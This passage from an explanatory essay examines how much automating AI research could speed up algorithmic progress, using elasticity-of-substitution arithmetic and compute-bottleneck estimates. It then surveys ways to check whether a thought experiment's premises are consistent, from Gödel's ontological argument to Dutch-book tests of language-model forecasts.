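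They suggest that readers who think SlowCorp would be badly hampered, but that a huge, fast workforce would hardly help, should explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops mattering.

The figure of 20 applies to *algorithmic* progress, meaning better methods for training and running models. Overall AI progress also depends on having more chips and data, so it would speed up less. If algorithmic progress sped up more than 20-fold, Greenblatt and Lifland would expect at least three years' worth of overall progress within one year.

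### What the symmetry assumes

The inference needs a premise about how labour and compute combine. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. When σ is low, extra labour is of little use without extra compute, and when it is high, either can largely stand in for the other. Let K be the amount of compute and L the amount of labour, set both to 1 for NormalCorp, and give them equal weight. A standard formula is then

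progress = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to

progress = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

Cutting labour 50-fold gives 1/(0.5 + 25), so progress is about 25 times slower. Raising labour 50-fold gives 1/(0.5 + 0.01), so progress is about twice as fast, and adding even more labour could not more than double it. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), and a 50-fold cut or increase in labour slows or speeds up progress by a factor of √50, or about 7.

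| Elasticity of substitution | With a fiftieth of the labour | With 50 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 times slower | No faster |
| 0.5 | 25.5 times slower | 2.0 times faster |
| 0.7 | 14.8 times slower | 3.4 times faster |
| 1 | 7.1 times slower | 7.1 times faster |
| 2.58 | 2.7 times slower | 18.6 times faster |

The two changes are symmetrical only when σ is 1. In every row the slow-down and the speed-up multiply to 50, apart from rounding, so a larger slow-down goes with a smaller speed-up. Someone who becomes more convinced that SlowCorp would be far slower, because chips can't replace researchers, should expect a smaller speed-up from AutomatedCorp.

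The inference works for someone who is unsure about the weights instead. If σ is 1 and labour has weight w, the slow-down and the speed-up are both by a factor of 50^w. A tenfold slow-down then implies a w of about 0.59 and a tenfold speed-up. If the weights are equal, a tenfold slow-down implies a σ of about 0.85 and only a fivefold speed-up. The intuition that SlowCorp would be 10 times slower is consistent with both cases, so it cannot by itself support the conclusion that AutomatedCorp would be 10 times faster.

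The companies differ in staff as well as time. Because people in large teams get in each other's way, Greenblatt and Lifland count SlowCorp's fivefold loss of staff as roughly a threefold loss of useful labour, and AutomatedCorp's 50-fold gain as roughly a threefold gain. Combined with the factor of 50 for time, this changes useful labour about 155-fold in each direction, leaving quality aside. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower and AutomatedCorp about 12 times faster, close to their "at least 10". A weight of 0.6 on labour raises both figures to about 20. If σ is 0.5 with equal weights, SlowCorp is nearly 80 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast.

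### Whether today's balance is special

Greenblatt and Lifland consider this possibility themselves, using the example of wheat. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times more water and the same land grows only a little more. Similarly, an AI company may have balanced its spending so that neither staff nor chips are in short supply, in which case a large cut to either would hurt more than an equally large increase would help.

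They are sceptical, for two reasons. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and research kept advancing. They conclude that the mix of inputs can vary widely without any one of them becoming a bottleneck. They also note that companies can't hire people who are much faster or much better at any salary, so spending on staff may understate the value of more labour.

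The second reason matters because low elasticity limits the speed-up severely only if compute already holds research back substantially. Suppose that σ is 0.5 but labour has a weight of 0.95 because it is what companies lack most today. Raising labour 50-fold then makes progress 14.5 times faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland add an argument about aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly, with researchers no better than our median. NormalCorp would look to these aliens as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could ask the same question about it. If we have no idea whether we are in the aliens' position or further along, we should expect similar gains from the step between the aliens and NormalCorp and the step between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. This justifies making similar guesses about the two steps, but does not show that the gains are equal. The argument also applies only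 to someone with no evidence about where research stands, as Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge.

Other asymmetries are easier to correct. People need time to get started, so a year of work may achieve more than 50 times as much as a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if this matters. The best researchers may also contribute far more than the rest, and SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people of a kind NormalCorp already has.

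They also stipulate that a lack of variety among the AIs is not a serious problem. One reader objected that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, much as a jury of copies repeats its mistakes. The authors reply that even if parallel work is heavily discounted, having 50 times as many workers would be worth a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase already assumed.

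### A company that has had no time to adapt

A reader who commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected to the first step, the guess about SlowCorp. In the reader's view, each of its researchers would have 625,000 H100s and hardly know how to use them. The largest training runs take longer than a week, so SlowCorp could not finish one. Today's methods suit today's ratio of labour to compute. That ratio has changed enormously, but over years in which researchers adapted.

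In a world that had always had SlowCorp's ratio, training runs would use many more chips at once and finish in a day, and researchers would have automated much of the search for good settings. A company in that world would still be slower than NormalCorp, but much faster than a SlowCorp dropped into ours. So SlowCorp is slow partly because it has little labour and partly because its methods don't suit it. AutomatedCorp's abundant labour would speed it up, but unsuitable methods would, if anything, slow it down too. Its researchers would, however, have decades of subjective time to improve those methods.

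This objection seems right and could change the result a lot. If unsuitable methods accounted for a factor of three in a tenfold slow-down, the lack of labour would account for a factor of only a little over three, and the corresponding speed-up would be just as small. The reader tried to imagine the adapted SlowCorp instead but had no intuition about it.

Another reader questioned the hardware assumptions. A company generally cannot finish a training run 50 times sooner by using 50 times as many chips, because the chips have to exchange results. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difficulty and suggest imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster. The reader answered that SlowCorp would then also need networks 50 times faster, permission to download data from websites 50 times faster, and quicker delivery of parts, while AutomatedCorp would need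 all of these to be slower. Greenblatt and Lifland replied that extra data and parts probably matter little over a year.

They may be right about that, but the thought experiment relies on how slow SlowCorp *seems*. Someone picturing half a billion chips on an ordinary network may think SlowCorp hopeless for reasons unrelated to labour, and this reader could not set those reasons aside. The reader proposed a version that needs no magic hardware. Each company has 200,000 chips for 50 years and staff of the same number and quality as before, but the companies now differ in how many hours people work, not in how long the research lasts. SlowCorp's staff work one four-hour session a year, for a total of 200 hours, or a little more than a week. The reader expected this company to get much more done than the original SlowCorp.

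### Experiments near the largest scale

The ten-million-fold growth in compute may also be less relevant than it looks. One reader argued that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute as such. These experiments are almost as large as a company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew as companies acquired more chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments they could run may hardly have changed. If so, the past decade does not show what happens when experiments become scarce relative to labour.

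The authors reply that this would require small experiments to reveal very little about large models, which they find implausible. They also suggest that AutomatedCorp could train smaller models. Training runs of about 10^25 operations might be a thousandth of the size it could otherwise manage, but the company could run many more experiments near that scale. They estimate that it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which would take about ten weeks to make up at 20 times the normal pace and more than two years at twice the normal pace.

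The critic accepted that this could work, but asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such a model might be too weak to learn either skill, in which case the experiments would be uninformative. Another reader said that many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones or even harm them, and guessed that companies usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale. The authors answer that if a strict version of this view were true, past algorithmic progress would be useless for much larger models, yet companies still use the transformer, the design behind most language models.

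The AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, and some new algorithms work only at large scale. However, the main resource a small experiment uses tends to be someone's coding time, which fast AI researchers could almost eliminate.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a scale-dependent algorithm that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25. Some of the past gains from such algorithms depended on growing compute, so past progress overstates what software research could achieve if compute stopped growing. But Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months,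 and the scale of their training changes little in that time.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from how AI companies have responded to prices. If companies shift heavily towards computing when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries, computing and staff are probably easy to substitute for each other. They use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

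Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they treat compute itself as the input, and at −0.10 when they use near-frontier experiments instead. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights, 50 times as much labour would make progress almost 19 times faster if σ is 2.58, and no faster if σ is zero. The estimates differ so much because compute became far cheaper relative to salaries, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew.

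Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but it changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

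The elasticity also affects whether a speed-up would keep growing. In a *software-only intelligence explosion*, AIs improve the algorithms they run on, the same chips can then run more of them, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel hinder each other, and φ determines whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. Labour L grows with A because better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers.

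If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F however many researchers there are, so growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would cause explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. This problem did not arise in the 1996 argument about ever-faster computers, but only because thinking was the sole input in that argument.

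Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* favours a low elasticity, partly based on other industries. A study of American manufacturing estimated 0.7 for labour and capital, and Epoch AI calculates that a value this low would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI also says that compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests but doesn't prove that software progress depends on experiments. It knows of no good estimate for AI research and does not rule out a value of 1 or more.

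Later economic models have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running AIs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model experimental or training compute, and states that it therefore cannot show when a shortage of either would prevent an intelligence explosion.

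### Marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024, Dario Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this into an economic model. In the model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them.

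In Jones's main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and a third of the budget goes to machines. If the machines became infinitely good at their current tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delays those tasks caused contributes a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on everything else contributes another 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

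Much larger gains are possible if machines also take over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines take over a quarter of those tasks, progress can speed up at most fourfold, but if they take over 90 per cent, the limit is 225-fold. These limits assume that all the machine tasks, including running experiments, become infinitely productive too.

At AutomatedCorp, AI does all the human work, but experiments still take as much compute as before. Suppose that labour and experiments each account for half of spending and σ is 0.5. Unlimited free labour then doubles the pace of research, as in the earlier calculation. If the company could also spend the saved salaries on chips, the pace would quadruple, but Greenblatt and Lifland keep compute fixed in their table.

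Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, and drug development much less, because it depends on experiments. AI research produces software but also relies heavily on experiments, so it does not fit clearly into either group.

### What AI companies have observed

No company has 200,000 automated researchers who match the best people in the field, so nobody can test the prediction directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can independently discover a new machine-learning method. Human researchers had recently published a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique was new to the models, and the agents tried to match its gains. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of those gains, although the agents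 used thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. These findings are compatible. If writing code took a third of a project's time and became instantaneous, the project would go only 1.5 times as fast, and less than that if people had to check the code. The findings are weak evidence about AutomatedCorp, because AI does all the work there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures lines of code, the number of experiments and the capability of the resulting models separately, and describes the agents' performance as uneven.

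Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI was helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process ran on its own, and that the company released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

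Kavukcuoglu's remarks may be consistent with the October report. A company can release models more often without making more progress each year, and AI can contribute a lot to research without increasing the pace of progress if further progress is getting harder. But "major factor" is not a measurement, and the October finding seems the better guide to how much faster research had become by then.

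Outside evaluators have found it hard to establish the size of the effect. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI research requires are also becoming harder to measure.

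AI companies have also begun to publish a simpler measure of their progress, *pretraining loss*. The better a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training, the lower its loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's figures in November, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies. Kaplan wants measures that could help companies pace development, and writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

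According to Kaplan, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it doesn't measure some of the abilities an automated researcher needs. We also can't tell from a falling loss curve how much of the improvement came from AI's contribution to the research.

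## How to check a set of premises

Readers found several hidden assumptions in the comparison of SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, but only by arguing about it in the comments. At least seven procedures make the search more systematic, and a short story is enough to try them out. One morning, a busy legislator makes 1,000 copies of herself and runs each one for a day at 1,000 times human speed. The copies do different tasks, continue to agree with one another, and answer comments from the public as they arrive.

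### Derive the consequences

The most direct procedure is to write down every premise, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and work out what follows. The story has five stipulations:

- *Copies*: there are 1,000 copies, identical at the start.
- *Speed*: each thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person for 24 hours.
- *Different tasks*: the copies divide the work among themselves.
- *One mind*: they stay of one mind throughout.
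- *Prompt replies*: they answer the public's comments as they arrive.

Multiplying one day by the speedup gives 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. People will easily accept that the copies stay of one mind if they picture a hectic day at the office, but probably not if they picture 1,000 people doing different jobs for 2.7 years.

Deriving a contradiction from a set of premises proves that they conflict, but failing to find one proves much less, because a contradiction may depend on a step that nobody has thought of. For example, the manuscript of the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God appeared in the early 1970s. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the argument's axioms contradict each other until 2013, when Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs, detected it automatically.

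Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the fault to Gödel's definition of an essence. He called a property an essence of a thing if it entails all of that thing's properties, but did not require the thing to have the essence itself. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. Nothing could have it and lack some other property, so it entails every property. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
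2. Gödel says that a thing necessarily exists if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing can have the impossible property, so nothing can necessarily exist.
3. Necessary existence is therefore an impossible property too, and entails every property, including its own opposite.
4. Gödel's axioms say that necessary existence is a "positive" property, that whatever a positive property entails is also positive, and that a property and its opposite are never both positive. Step 3 makes both positive.

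Leo-II found the impossible property by blind guessing, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo needed a long time to understand and verify its proof. The logician Dana Scott had already fixed the problem when he copied out Gödel's notes. He added that a property can be a thing's essence only if the thing has that property, which blocks the first step of the proof.

If an automatic prover searches for a contradiction for a minute and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the premises are consistent, because even good provers miss many proofs. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, turned the steps of these arguments into 294 theorems, all of which have proofs, and gave them to six automatic provers. Together, the provers proved 232 within a minute and failed to prove the other 62.

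### Find a case in which every premise holds

To prove that premises are consistent, one has to describe a situation in which they are all true. One situation is enough, even an artificial one, because contradictory premises cannot all be true in any situation. The version of Newcomb's problem in which a brain state influences both the prediction and the choice was such a situation. Programs called model finders search for these situations automatically. Benzmüller describes a routine in which researchers give each conjecture both to provers and to a model finder, and use the result to decide what to ask next.

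A recent example concerns integrated information theory, which says what a physical system must be like to have experiences. One requirement is that the system be more integrated than any of its parts, in a sense the theory defines mathematically. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux 2026) gives what appears to be the first proof that some system meets all the requirements. The system is a ring of on-off units. At each tick, a unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and the next two clockwise are on. The proof covers every ring of eight or more units, except when the number of units is a multiple of three, and a computer has checked each step of the proof.

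Mayeux's rings show that the theory's requirements are compatible, but not that they are the right requirements for experience. Some readers may even find the theory less plausible because such a simple ring meets them.

A consistent set of premises can also imply more than its author wanted. Scott's repaired axioms imply that everything true is *necessarily* true, so nothing could have happened otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues remark that one might conclude from this that there is no free will.

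If "of one mind" means only that the copies always vote the same way, it is easy to find a case that satisfies all five stipulations about the legislator. The copies could agree in the morning to vote as the original instructs, whatever they come to think later. The stipulations are then consistent, but the story is less interesting than the one most readers had in mind.

### Fit the quantities together

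When premises involve quantities, one can write each as a requirement and look for one set of values that satisfies them all. Scriven had not done this, so his argument about prediction needed the Compatibility Premise.

The legislator's copies need as much computing power as a million minds running at human speed, which is a lot but not a contradiction. The premise that they stay of one mind is harder to satisfy. Suppose every copy gives the others a one-minute report on its work at the end of each subjective day. With ten copies, each spends nine minutes a day listening. With 1,000, each spends 999 minutes, or almost 17 hours. They could instead read a joint summary, but if it takes an hour to read, it can give only 3.6 seconds to each copy's day. So a small team could do different tasks and keep up with each other's thinking, but 1,000 copies could not, at least by talking and reading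 as people do.

This procedure can prove a conflict only if the figures are right. Copies that could transfer memories directly might avoid this conflict, but the story would then need to include that ability as an explicit premise.

### Ask what else changes

A stipulation usually affects things its author does not mention. One can find them by going through the mind's inputs and tools, the people it deals with, and the prices and rules it lives under, and asking which would change. Hanson did this at length for his fast emulations.

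When one of the legislator's human aides takes an hour to find a document, a copy waits six subjective weeks for it. The rules of the legislature presumably give each member one vote and have no provision for copies. People who expect a careful answer within seconds will probably also write more often, and the copies' job would change if 10,000 comments a day became a million.

Such a list never ends. It can uncover a conflict, but it cannot establish that there are none left.

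### Turn the knobs

Dennett recommends "turning the knobs" of a thought experiment, which means changing its details one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This matters in the Churchlands' luminous room, which is dark only because the man moves the magnet too slowly.

If the legislator's copies run at normal speed, they live through a single day, during which they can easily stay in agreement and answer comments at an ordinary pace. At ten times normal speed, they live through ten days, which is still manageable. The difficulties grow as the speed rises, even though nothing else in the story changes. One can also lower the speed, as Greenblatt and Lifland did with SlowCorp. A copy that runs 1,000 times slower than a person gets 86 seconds of thought in a day, which may not be enough to answer one comment. Prompt replies therefore require a mind that runs at roughly the public's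 pace or faster, and conversation becomes awkward at either extreme.

The task in a thought experiment can also be varied. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conversation in Searle's Chinese room with a request for the nth digit of pi, which the man looks up in a book. In this version, nobody feels that the man lacks an understanding that a person would have, because the task doesn't require any. Searle's conclusion therefore depends on choosing a task that people associate with understanding.

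Changing the details in this way shows what a judgement depends on, but not whether the judgement is correct, especially for cases far outside anyone's experience.

### Describe the case from each side

A thought experiment about a fast mind, a copy or a predictor involves at least two observers, but writers often describe it from only one side. For example, a citizen who writes to a legislator may get a reply four seconds later, after a copy of the legislator has thought about the message for an hour of its own time. The citizen sees no problem with this arrangement.

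Now suppose that 10,000 comments arrive evenly over the day. Each copy receives ten, one every 100 subjective days, so the public's one day of correspondence lasts 2.7 years for the copies. If a citizen responds to a reply after an hour, the copy has waited six weeks and may have to look up what the conversation was about. A copy who answers a comment at five in the afternoon is 11 months older than she was at nine that morning.

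Two descriptions can differ without contradicting each other. The citizen says the reply came quickly and the copy says the next message came slowly, and both are right because they are using different clocks. There is a conflict only if the two sides disagree about the same fact, as they seemed to in Norton's example of the rod and the slot.

### Trace a path from the present

Stories about advanced AI often begin with a powerful system in a world that otherwise resembles today's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly weaker one, which will already have changed the world. The powerful system then arrives in a world where its rivals, its users and the authorities have all had practice with weaker systems.

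Before a legislator could run 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, other people would probably have run ten copies at ten times human speed. By then, legislatures would have had to decide whether a copy may act for a member. Citizens might also be using fast assistants to write and answer letters, in which case the copies would not have to wait for comments to arrive at a human pace.

Failing to find a plausible path to a situation is a reason to doubt it as a forecast, but it does not make the situation inconsistent. It hardly matters to a thought experiment like Block's lookup table, which only has to be logically possible. Christiano's point also relies on the expectation that technology will develop gradually, and a sudden breakthrough could leave the world no time to adjust.

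### Comparing premises two at a time

People who write scenarios for governments and companies face a similar problem on a larger scale. In *morphological analysis*, they list the main factors in a situation and the possible values of each. A scenario is a choice of one value per factor. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a study of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The study had five factors with three or four values each, which gave 768 combinations.

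Checking every combination would take too long, so a group of experts checks whether each pair of values could occur together. This is called *cross-consistency assessment*. The Swedish study needed only 144 comparisons. If a pair is impossible, the group rules out every combination that contains it. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, writes that this can remove 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations.

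Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. A plan to build bomb shelters only in the largest cities *logically* contradicts a plan to give everyone in the country equally good shelters. Preventing earthquakes is *empirically* impossible, at least for now. Giving crews specialised equipment but no training is possible, but planners may reject it on *normative* grounds, as bad practice. Only the first two reasons matter for a thought experiment, because a situation can be consistent even if nobody should bring it about.

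The legislator's five stipulations make ten pairs:

| | Copies | Speed | Different tasks | One mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fits | | | |
| Different tasks | Fits | Fits | | |
| One mind | Fits | Doubtful | Doubtful | |
| Prompt replies | Fits | Doubtful | Fits | Fits |

The copies' speed makes it harder to maintain that there is one mind, because they age 2.7 years and may no longer agree with the woman they came from. Giving them different tasks also makes this harder, because copies that receive different inputs diverge. Speed also makes the meaning of "prompt" unclear, since a reply that is immediate for the public can be part of a conversation that takes the copy months.

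The morning's and the evening's comments may get different answers, but this is a consequence of Speed, so it is not a reason to mark the last pair, One mind and Prompt replies, as doubtful too. Ritchey warns against treating an indirect connection as a direct one, because this counts the same constraint twice and can rule out combinations that would work.

Ritchey calls the method a "garbage detector" because vague terms become obvious when people have to compare them with everything else. Here the vague term is "of one mind". It could mean that the copies have the same memories, which stops being true within moments, that they have the same values, which might stay true for years, or that they vote the same way, which they could agree to do.

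No pair in the table is impossible, so the method would find no inconsistency in the story. The serious problem comes from combining four stipulations: Copies, Speed, Different tasks and One mind. The copies could do different tasks and remain of one mind if they ran at normal speed and so lived for only a day, or if there were only ten of them. The Chinese room has a similar problem, since any two of its premises about the room's speed, the lone man and the size of the program can be true together, but not all three. Anyone who checks the pairs therefore has to check larger groups too, and the number of those grows quickly.

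The legislator's story is easy to repair. She could collect the day's 10,000 comments and start the copies in the evening. If each copy spends an hour on each of ten comments, the work takes ten subjective hours, or 36 seconds of real time. The copies still think nearly alike when they finish, and everyone gets a considered reply the same day. This version drops only two details, that the copies run for a whole day and that they answer comments as they arrive.

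### Cross-impact balances

Some combinations are possible but unlikely to last, because each part of the situation pushes the others to change. *Cross-impact balance analysis*, which Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out mathematically, looks for combinations that hold together. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Let C_ij(k, l) be the score for the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j, and let z_i be the state of factor i in a given scenario. The scenario counts as consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

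Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l).

For each factor, one adds up all the influences on each of its possible states. The state that the scenario gives the factor must score at least as high as any other.

Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who each agree with a statement, disagree or are indifferent. In one scenario, Helen agrees and Max disagrees, and these two are the only people who influence Nancy:

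| Influence on Nancy | Agree | Indifferent | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen agrees | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Max disagrees | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In the scenario, Nancy disagrees, but agreeing has the highest total, so the scenario is inconsistent. The five people have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations of opinions, and only two pass the test. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and everyone else disagrees.

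This inconsistency is much weaker than a contradiction, because Nancy could disagree in spite of Helen, as people often do. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) points out that the scores only rank influences by strength, yet the method adds them up as though they were measurements, so a consistent scenario reflects the judgement of one panel. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines the method with simulated experts for scenarios that run to 2050. If a single model plays all the experts, they may share its mistakes.

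For thought experiments, the method is most useful after the contradictions have been removed. It can help when the premises allow either answer to a question but other parts of the story favour one. An example is whether voters would keep trusting a legislator whose copies answer their letters.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A set of probabilities can be inconsistent too. If someone gives a Republican a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and a Democrat a 60 per cent chance of winning the same one, both figures can't be right. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are consistent, or *coherent*, exactly when nobody can place a set of bets against them that makes a profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*.

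Researchers use this result to test language models without waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Someone who bets at these probabilities on each range and against their combination, with equal stakes, gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the share does.

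The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that adjusting a model's forecasts to pass particular checks did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster can pass some checks by answering 50 per cent to every question.

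Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. One tests whether the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50 per cent to one and 60 per cent to the other. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58 per cent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles. The most informative check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the questions from forecasting websites. The check on opposites was a poor guide to forecasting error, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

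Models do better on some simpler tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two of them, including one that checks that a model doesn't give bitcoin a higher chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000. Training may help with harder tests. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes makes models more coherent.

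Checking each forecaster separately can miss conflicts between them. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes a system that used four specialist models to forecast which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026. Each model estimated the probability for one sector, without being told that the four sectors covered every possibility. Each estimate was reasonable on its own, but they added up to 250 per cent. Kotawala's method can detect and repair such conflicts while the system is running, if someone specifies how the questions are related.

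### Premises that nobody wrote down

A checker for thought experiments has the same limitation. Ajmani and colleagues propose writing thought experiments as numbered steps, in formal logic where that helps, and testing whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are true. They do not require that anyone could carry the experiment out. Their version of the Chinese room runs roughly as follows:

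1. The mind is a program that runs on the brain.
2. Therefore a computer can do any task that a mind can do.
3. A mind can understand Chinese.
4. A computer cannot understand Chinese.
5. This contradicts step 2, so the mind is not a program that runs on the brain.

A proof checker would flag the unexplained move from step 1 to step 2, which could lead the author to state a hidden premise about what computers can run. It would accept step 4 as a premise, although Searle's critics deny it and the story about the room was supposed to establish it. It could not detect that the man needs 6,000 years for each token, because no line mentions time. Someone would first have to add how many operations the program needs, how fast a man works and how soon the room replies. Simple arithmetic would then show the conflict.

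Formal proof also can't correct a mistaken idea about what can be proved. Mayeux at first expected the integrated information of the rings to grow much faster than it does, and built a substantial part of the formal proof on that expectation. Every inference could be correct even though the expectation was wrong. Mayeux found the mistake by noticing that a ring has too few parts of the required kind for such fast growth.

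People supply missing premises without noticing. Anyone who reads that a property is the essence of a thing will assume that the thing has that property. This may be why philosophers overlooked the contradiction in Gödel's axioms for about forty years. They could read this assumption, which Scott added as a clause, into Gödel's definition, while the theorem prover Leo-II used only what Gödel had written.

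## Whether a flawed premise spoils the thought experiment

Scott repaired Gödel's axioms by adding one clause. Some philosophers doubt that thought experiments about people can be repaired so easily, because nobody can say how much of the ordinary world has to change along with the stipulation. Kathleen Wilkes made the best-known case for this view in her 1988 book *Real People*, which argues that philosophers should study personal identity through real scientific cases instead of thought experiments.

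### How much background a case needs

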